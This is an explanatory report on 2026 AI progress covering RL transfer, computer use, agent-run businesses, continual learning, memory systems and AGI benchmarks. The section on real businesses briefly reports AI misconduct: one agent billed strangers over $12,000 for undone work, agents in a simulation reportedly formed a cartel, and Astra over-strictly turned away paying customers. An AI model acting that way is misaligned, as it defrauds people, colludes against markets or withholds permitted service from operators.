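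Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained their own model, which gave them more control over what it had learned before RL. They trained it to shorten strings of letters by simple rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". They then set problems that were too long to finish within the output limit unless the model combined several steps into one. On the two hardest groups of problems, the pretrained model solved nothing in 1,024 tries per problem, but after RL the model could solve such problems within 16 tries. It produced valid combined steps that did not appear in its pretraining data.

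The researchers also tried a simpler method, training the model to imitate its own successful answers. The model improved faster at first but then levelled off, because imitation copies everything in a successful answer, including invalid steps. GRPO also uses the failures. Suppose an invalid shortcut appears in one of four successful answers and three of four failed ones. GRPO makes the model less likely to use the shortcut because it was more common among the failures, whereas imitation reinforces it because of the one success.

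A similar experiment with a pretrained language model, Qwen3-4B, tested whether the combined steps were more than memorised strings. The model had to simplify logic circuits. After RL, it correctly applied one particular simplification to 7 of 9 circuits, although training had never required that simplification.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that both camps can be right, because the result depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, RL mostly makes them more frequent. If it has the component skills but rarely combines them, RL can teach the combination, as long as at least a few attempts succeed. If it lacks the component skills, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments, small models that could reliably perform every component did not improve when no complete solution turned up during training. A modest number of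 worked examples was enough for RL to start improving them.

Whether a solution is too rare to learn from depends on the compute budget. If a model tries each of 1,000 questions 16 times, a solution that occurs once in 100,000 tries would appear about once every six passes through the questions. More compute can make such solutions usable, as can modest algorithmic improvements such as giving partial credit or ordering the tasks better.

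A model could also become able to do long projects just by sharpening skills it already has. If a task takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Even a new ability might not carry over to other tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter base model with RL on mathematics alone.

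| Type of test | Before | After RL on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | about 51% |
| Conversation, instructions and similar | 45.7% | 53.2% |

The paper reports 60.0% for other reasoning after RL, but the four scores behind it average 51%. Most of the seemingly strong transfer to other reasoning comes from one planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Scores on the other three tests, which cover science, code and medicine, rose by about 10 points on average. The training method also made a big difference. When Huan and colleagues trained the same model to imitate a larger model's step-by-step solutions, its score on the last group of tests fell to 21.1%.

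In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 open models before and after RL and found much less transfer. Average accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in other subjects. Training on mathematics or code improved performance on the other but did little for law, finance or medicine.

One likely reason for the difference is the starting point. Huan and colleagues started from a raw base model, which had not yet learned to answer questions properly or reason at length. The models in Hu and colleagues' study had mostly learned to do both already, so they had fewer general skills left to gain from RL. If so, the first round of RL on mathematics transfers widely, while later rounds bring more specialised gains.

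Results also depend on which subject a model is trained on and which it is tested on. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that training on mathematics helped every other subject tested, while training on the others did little for mathematics or made it worse. But in *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics improved puzzle-solving and often harmed coding. Games may be a better source of general skill than their history suggests. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a small model trained on text-based games improved by 21.8% on algebra, even though it made little progress on the games themselves.

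Transfer runs mostly from open-ended work to checkable work. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that models trained on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the answers, improved at mathematics almost as much as models trained on mathematics, which suggests that they already had much of the mathematical skill. Training with an automatic checker, however, soon stopped improving open-ended answers. Developers can widen the range of checkable subjects by using a model as the checker. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this for medicine, chemistry and economics, but the method still needed reference answers written by experts.

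The gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks is much larger for agents, which take many actions instead of giving one answer. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in one environment at a time and tested it in four others.

| Training environment | Change there, in points | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
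| Online shop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| Answering questions by searching | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| Crafting items in a game | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| Household chores | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| Moving around a grid | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Within an environment, the skills carried over well. A model trained only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. But training on the grid world cut the shopping score from 28.6% to 10.3%. Training on a mixture of all five environments gave good results in each, which shows that one model can hold many skills but not that it can handle a new environment. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), training in environments with more information to process and more planning seemed to preserve skill elsewhere better, though the researchers had too few environments to be sure.

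These studies used small models and few environments, so they are weak evidence about the largest systems. The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for the previous version, and that it improved even on tasks Anthropic had never explicitly trained it to do. Such a large gain suggests that broad training transfers better than the small studies imply. But outsiders don't know what else was in the training data, so they can't tell how unfamiliar those tasks were.

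### Why mathematics came before office software

Mathematics is the best case for RL on checkable tasks. Two months before Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI released new results on prime numbers obtained with GPT-6 Astra. One shows that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best bound of 240. The model could not have copied these proofs, since nobody had found them before. They don't settle the pass@k debate, because nobody knows how often the base models would have found them in an enormous number of tries. But in practice it hardly matters whether RL created an ability or made a one-in-a-billion success dependable.

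Using a computer is also checkable, since a program can confirm that an order went through or that a form has the right entries, but progress was slower. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel attributed this to training's need to repeat a task many times from the same starting point. A thousand agents can't practise the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of Gmail or Slack instead, but this takes a lot of work. Patel expected computer use to improve quickly once AI could build accurate copies itself. He saw no such solution for running a business or winning a court case, where the result may take months.

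GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is a partial test. The last column shows the new model's gain as a share of the gap between the older model's score and 100%.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding items on a screen) | 76.9% | 92.7% | 68% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 28% |
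| OSWorld 2.0 (tasks on a whole computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% | 20% |

Much of this fits Patel's account. Screenshots are as easy to reuse as mathematics problems, and Astra improved a lot at reading them. It improved less at the longer tasks, for which developers have to build working software. OpenAI says it gave Astra targeted training for professional environments, and scores on business workflows more than doubled. Hindustan Times reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 53.9% on the same test by November.

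OSWorld fits less well, because it shows the smallest gain in the table even though the version used there works offline and developers can reset it as often as they like. The real shortage may be of different tasks to train on, since replaying one test doesn't provide thousands of others. Patel also mentions that models see less good visual material in pretraining and that video quickly fills their context windows. The scores don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that progress on computer use with RL was slow but possible.

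### Fifteen businesses that lost money

Running a business is one of Patel's examples of work that developers can't replay. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each ran five real businesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business started with $1,000, a bank account, a browser and the ability to take payments. The agents could not send unsolicited sales messages and had to deliver within 24 hours. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours, and all 15 lost money.

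| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including one who wanted a Santa actor and could have had one in time. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi similarly complains that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what people want. Fable was better at selling but spent heavily on advertising. About 1.7% of people who clicked its ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. Fable's businesses spent roughly $1,711 in total. At a 4% rate, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,642, so the businesses would almost have broken even, ignoring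 any extra delivery costs.

The trial is weak evidence of a fundamental inability, because few human founders make a profit in their first 77 hours and the trial included none for comparison. An earlier trial, described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), went worse. Seven models were given $300 each for 72 hours, and none earned any revenue. One billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done.

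Models do much better in a simulated business. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average in Andon Labs' vending machine simulation. The contrast fits Patel's argument, but the simulated business was also simpler and ran for much longer. Results in real businesses can also improve over time. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) in June that after a year of running a real vending machine, he doubted humans could do much better than the AI. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and running a vending machine is a much smaller job than inventing a business.

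A developer could afford to use such trials for training. At the average loss of $183, a thousand attempts would cost about $183,000, which is tiny compared with what AI companies spend on compute. But a thousand agents would compete for the same customers and change the market they were learning about. Each attempt would also provide very little feedback, since the 15 businesses made only 12 sales in total.

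### The algorithm or the supply of environments

For work that software can imitate, the supply of training environments looks like a more immediate limit than the learning algorithms. Agents improved greatly in the environments they trained in, and a single model could learn several at once. Developers can extend this to more office work by building more copies of real software, and models can do more of that building as they get better at programming. A skill that takes 10,000 attempts to learn is practical to train if each attempt takes a few minutes on a computer.

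However, the supply of environments matters so much because the algorithm needs so many attempts. People can't replay business or politics either, but they learn from a few experiences and a lot of background knowledge. An algorithm that could do the same would make most of the missing environments unnecessary. In that sense, a shortage of environments and an inefficient algorithm are the same problem, which developers can reduce by building more environments or by improving the algorithm. Where nobody can build a realistic copy of the task, only a better algorithm would help, unless skills from other training carry over.

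Gains from reinforcement learning (RL) on checkable tasks might carry over if RL teaches models to learn quickly within a session. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that this can happen in small games with quick feedback. Patel doubts that it will extend to projects lasting months. He cites a remark by Amodei that models can get worse when they handle longer inputs than they trained on, though Patel admits he may be reading too much into it.

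A direct test would repeat the CoinRun experiment with whole kinds of work instead of game levels. Developers would train otherwise identical models in 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, with the same total practice, and test them on jobs unlike any in training. If scores on the unfamiliar jobs kept rising as the number of environments grew, more environments would be the answer. If scores levelled off well below human performance, the case for a new algorithm would be much stronger.

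## Whether memory can replace learning in the weights

Patel's doubt about projects lasting months comes partly from his own attempts to use AI at work. He told Amodei in February 2026 that models do about a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, and that he can't help them improve as he would an employee. His human video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like. A deployed model's weights don't change, so it can learn about a particular job only from its input.

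Amodei thinks that may be enough. He expects that a model good at using a computer will study the old interviews, the history of edits and the comments on Twitter, question the staff and then do the editing. He also said that Anthropic's engineers rarely complain that Claude hasn't worked at the company for a year, because it can read the code they are working on. Patel replied that programming is unusual, since a codebase already records much of what a newcomer needs to know. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests, in support of Amodei's side, that AI may not need to learn in its weights as people do in their brains, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

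In his June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship. He estimates that 30–50% of a lab's compute goes to running models for users, and complains that the models don't improve from this use. He also thinks people generalise better than models because they compress what they learn, whereas a model's context keeps growing.

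### How a model learns from its input

A transformer turns each token of its input into several lists of numbers, including a key, which other tokens can match, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The token that the model is currently processing also produces a query. Multiplying the query and a key entry by entry and adding the results gives a score for how well they match. Leaving out a scaling constant, the model then calculates:

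attention share of a token = e^score ÷ (sum of e^score over all tokens)

output = sum of (attention share × value) over all tokens

Suppose a manager has written that invoices over £500 need a second signature, and the model is now handling one for £700. For simplicity, suppose also that the manager's message is a single token with a score of 2, and that there are two other tokens with scores of 0. The message gets 7.4 ÷ 9.4, or 79%, of the attention, so its value dominates the output. The model follows the rule without any change to its weights, but only while the message is in its input.

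The model stores all the keys and values in a KV cache, which grows with the input, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. Suppose a hypothetical model has 60 layers and stores eight keys and eight values per layer for each token, with 128 numbers in each and two bytes per number. One token then takes up about 246,000 bytes, and a million tokens take up 246 gigabytes. The number of comparisons grows even faster, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Processing a thousand times as much text takes about a million times as many comparisons. Newer designs reduce both memory use and the number of comparisons, for example by restricting some layers to recent text.

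Accuracy can fall as well. With 1,000 irrelevant tokens instead of two, the manager's message drops from a 79% share to 0.7%. Its score would have to rise from 2 to 8.2 to restore the 79% share, so the model has to distinguish relevant tokens from irrelevant ones much more sharply. Real models run many such searches in parallel, which makes the problem less severe than in this example.

The length of training passages is another cause. A model trained on passages of 100,000 tokens has never had to connect two facts 500,000 tokens apart. Amodei described this mismatch and called longer contexts an engineering problem rather than a research problem. Patel wondered whether training on longer passages would mean training on fewer of them with the same compute.

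### Six months of work in tokens

The context length needed depends on how much of the job the context has to record. The estimates below assume 125 working days and four tokens for every three words.

| What the record includes | Tokens per day | Tokens in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words of messages and documents | 13,000 | 1.7 million |
| Five hours of reading and conversation, at 150 words a minute | 60,000 | 7.5 million |
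| The same, plus a 1,000-token screenshot every ten seconds for eight hours | 2.9 million | about 370 million |

In January 2026, Transformer reported that several models had context windows of 1–2 million tokens, so the written record might already fit. Adding conversation would require a window about four to eight times as long. A video editor's work is mostly visual and might require a window hundreds of times as long.

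Keeping 7.5 million tokens in a KV cache would be expensive but possible. The invented model above would need about 1.8 terabytes for them. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has about 14 terabytes of fast memory, so it could hold the caches of seven such digital employees at once if the model itself took up no room.

People don't remember six months of work word for word. If 1% of the 7.5 million tokens were worth keeping, the useful part would be 75,000 tokens and would fit easily. But choosing the right 1% is difficult, because a detail may not turn out to matter until months later.

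### Notes and summaries

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional work, sets out the options in one formula:

(new weights, new saved state) = update(old weights, old saved state, experience)

Memory systems do not change the model's weights. They change only the saved state, which is everything the harness keeps outside the model, such as notes and instructions.

The simplest memory is a file of notes that the model writes and then reads at the start of each session. Larger systems save records in a database and search it. The search software turns each record into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same for the current request, and copies the closest matches into the context. Meta researchers introduced this kind of retrieval in 2020, and Transformer reports that Claude remembers users by consulting a separate database. Saved notes keep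 their exact wording, people can read, correct or delete them, and a later model can use them. But anything not written down is lost, and the search can miss relevant records. For example, a note that the Lisbon office closes early on Fridays might not come up when someone schedules a delivery to Portugal.

Compaction, the summarising that helped GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, works within a long session. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both do it automatically when the context is almost full. The summary keeps the plan and the main findings, but the model can't recover omitted details unless the harness has saved the original. Losses also build up. If each compaction keeps 95% of the remaining important facts, about 36% are left after 20 compactions.

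### Changing the weights after release

The winning ARC systems used test-time training, which changes a system's weights while it is in use, to adapt to each puzzle. *Continual Learning Exam* points out that test-time training contributes to continual learning only if the system keeps the useful changes for later work.

Google's Titans design puts a small memory network next to a frozen main model. According to Transformer, the small network updates its own weights when an input is surprising. Suppose it predicts 0 where the right value is 10, and each update removes 40% of the error. Its prediction moves to 4, then 6.4, then 7.8, and the updates get smaller as the error, and so the surprise, shrinks. Unlike a KV cache, this memory stays the same size however much text the model processes. But it stores only an approximation, and new updates can overwrite old information, as in catastrophic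 forgetting.

A later Google prototype called Hope has parts that update at different speeds, so fast ones can track the immediate context while slow ones keep stable patterns. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* reports that Hope beat a standard transformer at predicting text and at common-sense reasoning in Google's tests. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said the results did not solve forgetting. He also said companies like fixed weights because a model that worked yesterday should work today, while one that kept learning might behave differently for different users.

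In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues had a model with 27 billion parameters edit its own weights without gradient descent. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model examined its failed mathematics answers and found an internal pattern that distinguished finished answers from those that ran out of space. It then weakened that pattern, and its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. Correcting a bad habit in this way is useful, but it is much less than learning an unfamiliar job.

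Periodic retraining is closest to what Patel wants. Datawizz (2026), a company that sells the service, gives the example of a customer support model. When an employee edits the model's suggested reply, the software records the edited version as better, and when a customer reopens a case, it records a failure. Developers then train the model on these examples and test the new version before releasing it. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, propose a similar service that aims to help agents learn from little experience.

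To limit the cost and the forgetting, developers can train only a small addition to the weights, as the ARC contest systems did. LoRA is one such technique. Transformer reports that Google lets customers adapt its Gemini models this way, but that the technique suits small adjustments better than large new skills. Retraining can build in habits that are hard to put into words and that take up no space in the context. But it leaves no readable record of where each habit came from, and the model learns nothing new between updates. Datawizz itself lists noisy feedback, overfitting to recent requests and the loss of earlier abilities among the known problems.

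### Measuring what experience adds

A high score on a long task doesn't show that a system learned anything along the way, because a strong model might have done just as well without the earlier experience. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run each system twice. In one run it keeps its experience from one problem to the next, and in the other it starts each problem afresh. The gain is the difference in score, as a share of the room for improvement:

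gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

The benchmark has 301 problems in six areas: software, databases, radio signals, disease studies, sales forecasting and poker. In the database task, the system answers 40 questions about product reviews stored under unhelpful names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The system can make up to 15 exploratory searches per question, and its score is the fraction it doesn't use. If it needs nine searches without experience and three with it, its score rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The score could have risen by at most 0.6, so the gain is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 67%. Halfway through, the database's table names and formats change, so the system has to discard some of what it has learned.

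The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page in late November 2026 included these results, averaged over the six areas:

| How the system keeps experience | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.1% | $39 |
| Notes written by the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
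| Full history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $50 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | $18 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | $18 |
| Notes written by the model | GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | $14 |
| Codex, with compaction | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | $27 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 7.7% | $63 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. That holds for notes and for ACE, which cost more than three times as much as the full history and gained less than half as much. The conclusion is doubtful for Mem0, which gained more than the full history with the same model, although its final scores were lower. The original paper's margins of error for those two systems are also wide, at around six to nine percentage points.

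Systems often stuck to a wrong belief they had formed early, even after feedback that their answers were wrong. Others relied too heavily on the latest problem and forgot older ones that had become relevant again. In the disease studies, the systems learned almost nothing, apparently because misleading correlations threw them off. Asawa and colleagues also distinguished between gains that appeared as soon as conditions changed, which must come from older knowledge, and gains made while conditions stayed the same. Sonnet 4.6 with notes was best at carrying knowledge over. Sonnet 4.6 adapted faster with the full history, while GPT-5.4 with the full history carried over almost nothing.

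The benchmark has three important gaps. It tested no system that updates its weights, so it can't show whether updating them would work better. Snorkel AI is still working on human results, so nobody knows whether a person would gain 30% or 90%. Every model on the leaderboard dates from the spring or earlier, although the company's leaderboards for other tests already include Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

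Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues examined in *AGENTCL* how the choice of tasks affects such results. They built sequences in which a later task can reuse part of an earlier solution, a piece of evidence or a way of working, and compared them with ordinary sequences, which don't guarantee such reuse. They also built a memory system that stores past interactions, insights and skills and filters out unreliable experience. The tasks covered coding, research, and language and reasoning. On the designed sequences, memory systems differed clearly in how well they learned new things. On the ordinary sequences and on tasks held back for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made performance worse. A memory system can therefore look good or useless depending on how much the tasks have in common, which varies a lot between real jobs.

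### Newer models with memory

Two studies from the autumn tested more recent models. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of machine-learning problems, usually with a 30-minute limit for each. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from problem to problem, while another started each problem afresh. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the copies with experience led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the end, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still did better with experience.

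Much of the early lead came from starting faster. An agent scores zero until it submits a working solution, and experience let one model, Kimi K3, do so 9.2 minutes sooner. Some agents were also given written insights from earlier problems. Relevant insights changed how the agents began and what they tried, but did not consistently improve their final results. The modest final effect may also be due to the tasks, since an agent that can solve a problem from scratch in half an hour has little need of experience. An employer would still value the time saved, but the saving is uncertain for the stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead averaged 6.1 points over the whole time limit, while repeated runs of the same comparison differed by up to 7.1 points.

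*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 sequences of five assignments each. In one sequence, an engineer's assistant first lists the bug fixes that a chip design is missing. It later adapts and tests the fixes, checks the chip's security, and writes a notice for customers about chips already sold. To pass an assignment, an agent must meet every requirement on a checklist that averages 27 items, and an agent that fails one assignment can't attempt the rest. Agents kept their notes and skills throughout, but their weights were frozen.

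The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of assignments when it could revise a failed submission once after feedback. It passed the first assignment in 86% of sequences but completed all five in only 23%. Most of that drop comes from multiplying the chances of passing each stage, so it is weak evidence that the system fails to build on experience. At each later stage, the system passed between 66% and 85% of the sequences that got that far, with no steady decline. The exam also didn't include agents that start each task afresh for comparison, so it can't show how much memory helped.

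*ContinualSkillBench* shows that the harness matters, with six models averaging 28.2% in the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.8% in OpenClaw. The harnesses differ in more than memory, but the gap suggests that developers can still improve agents a lot without changing the weights. The paper also found that stronger models benefit more reliably than weaker ones from maintaining their own library of skills, so better models may make memory systems more useful.

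### What became of the 2026 forecasts

Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it looked, and he was more specific when he spoke to Patel in February 2026. He described in-context learning as a somewhat weaker and shorter-term version of learning on the job. He also saw a "good chance" that developers would solve continual learning in a single model within a year or two, which would be by February 2028 at the latest.

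Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, and by early December less than a month of the year remained. His prediction is hard to judge because he didn't define "satisfying". Developers had largely achieved it if it means that an agent can use notes and a long history to start related work faster, but the published results fall short if it means learning a job as a good employee does. The best systems on Continual Learning Bench achieved about a quarter of the possible gain, and the best one on the *Continual Learning Exam* failed more than half the assignments. The agents in both tests still had frozen weights.

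The main reason for caution is that the gain of about a quarter comes from models released before most of the year's rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores. The evidence for Patel's side is also incomplete, because none of these studies compared a good memory system with an agent that learned the same job in its weights.

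## How researchers measure progress toward broad competence

General AI needs many abilities besides learning a job over several months. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, two of the industry's best-known leaders said that AI already had enough of them. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman called the release the start of "the AGI era" and added, "I do think we're there."

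The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man named a definition or a test. The society therefore assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, from Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. For Turing's game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, and it found no direct evaluation of Astra on several other proposed dimensions. It also found no generally accepted test for AGI.

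Brockman's earlier definition, AI that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, is at least specific enough to check. Astra scored 72.6% on whole-computer tasks and 41.4% on business workflows. Those scores are hard to reconcile with "almost any", although they don't show how a competent office worker would do on the same tests.

The society also warned against crediting one system with another's work. Days after the two statements, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it.

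### Ten tasks for the "G" in AGI

Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on for a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. The AI would have to follow a new film and a new novel, write accurate short biographies, write legal briefs without inventing cases, and learn almost any new video game within hours. It would also have to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description and convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check. The other three tasks are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Marcus and Brundage said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

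To pass the Marcus-Brundage test, a system must succeed at eight of ten tasks. Three of the tasks require prize-winning work, so a system must do at least one of those to pass. Very few people could do that, and probably nobody could do eight of the ten. A system could therefore fail the test and still be more broadly competent than any human.

Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that converting proofs is within reach, and its ARC-AGI-3 results are relevant to the video game task. The prize-worthy tasks depend on judges' taste. The list is also a weak test of learning, since only the video game task clearly requires a system to pick up something new in a short time.

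### Levels and ability profiles

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a grid called *Levels of AGI*. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones, and the other grades their performance.

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
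| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

In Morris and colleagues' framework, a general system reaches a performance level by meeting that level's standard on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They classify the protein-folding program AlphaFold as a superhuman narrow system and the ChatGPT of 2023 as an emerging general one.

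The grid doesn't specify which tasks to include or how many count as "most". Suppose a model reaches the 99th percentile on 40 tasks out of 100, the 60th on another 30 and the 20th on the rest. It is at or above the median on 70 tasks, so it counts as Competent if "most" means more than half, but only as Emerging if "most" means 80%.

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems against that standard. The score gives equal weight to ten abilities, taken from a long-established psychological theory of human intelligence: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing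 long-term memories.

A system that scores 9.5 points on each of nine abilities and 0.5 on the tenth has the same total, 86%, as one that scores 8.6 on all ten. The table compares the two systems under three ways of combining their scores. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores' product, penalises a very low score more heavily than adding the scores does.

| | Nine abilities at 95%, one at 5% | All ten at 86% |
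|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (the published method) | 86% | 86% |
| Geometric mean | 71% | 86% |
| Lowest score | 5% | 86% |

The best choice depends on whether the other abilities can compensate for the missing one. A system with weak hearing can work from transcripts and remain useful in most offices, but one that can't store long-term memories forgets every client and every correction unless its harness stores them. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that a system scoring 90% overall with no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. Someone who thinks continual learning is the main missing ability could accept a score of 90% and still say that AGI requires a new algorithm.

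### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many existing benchmarks. A simple average would be unfair, because models take different tests and some tests are much harder than others. The index instead gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty, and finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores under this formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

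If a test has a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 160, a model with a capability of 160 should score 50%, and one with a capability of 166 should score 65%. On a test with the same slope but a difficulty of 180, the second model should score only 20%. Because some models have taken more than one test, researchers can compare a new model with an old one even if the two never took the same test.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Astra led the overall index in mid-September 2026 with a score of 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Astra also set a record of 170 on a separate mathematics index. On the software engineering index, however, it scored 164 to Fable's 167, so someone who used the overall index to choose between them for programming would have picked the weaker model.

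The formula assumes that one number can summarise a model, which works reasonably well if scores on different tests rise together. But scores can rise together for reasons unrelated to general ability. If a company buys more training data for law, mathematics and programming every year, all three scores will rise even if training in one subject doesn't improve performance in the other two.

AI progress has not sped up equally in all areas. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, areas that developers have targeted and where programs can check answers. It found none on WeirdML V2, which tests models in a setting that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on, but there were too few early results to rule one out.

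### Difficulty measured in human hours

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human. It pays people with relevant expertise to attempt software tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

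For example, suppose a model's horizon is one hour and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles.

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model's horizon at 80% reliability is therefore only 15 minutes. The horizon measures difficulty by how long a task takes a human, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for an hour. It also doesn't mean that the model can do half of all one-hour jobs in the economy, because the curve covers only METR's kind of task.

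The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models were reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. That is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or about one every four months. Kinniment and colleagues put the current pace at one every 3.6 months.

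METR had to keep adding long tasks to measure horizons this long. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but this was soon too few. When Claude Opus 4.6 appeared, its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that models could do nearly all the tasks in the collection, and that the human times for many of the longest tasks were guessed instead of measured. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete.

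Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. By March she thought that guess was much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although it comes from different tasks.

Two reanalyses tested the reliability of METR's time horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. Including the people who failed, whom METR leaves out of its averages, raised horizons by 28–47%.

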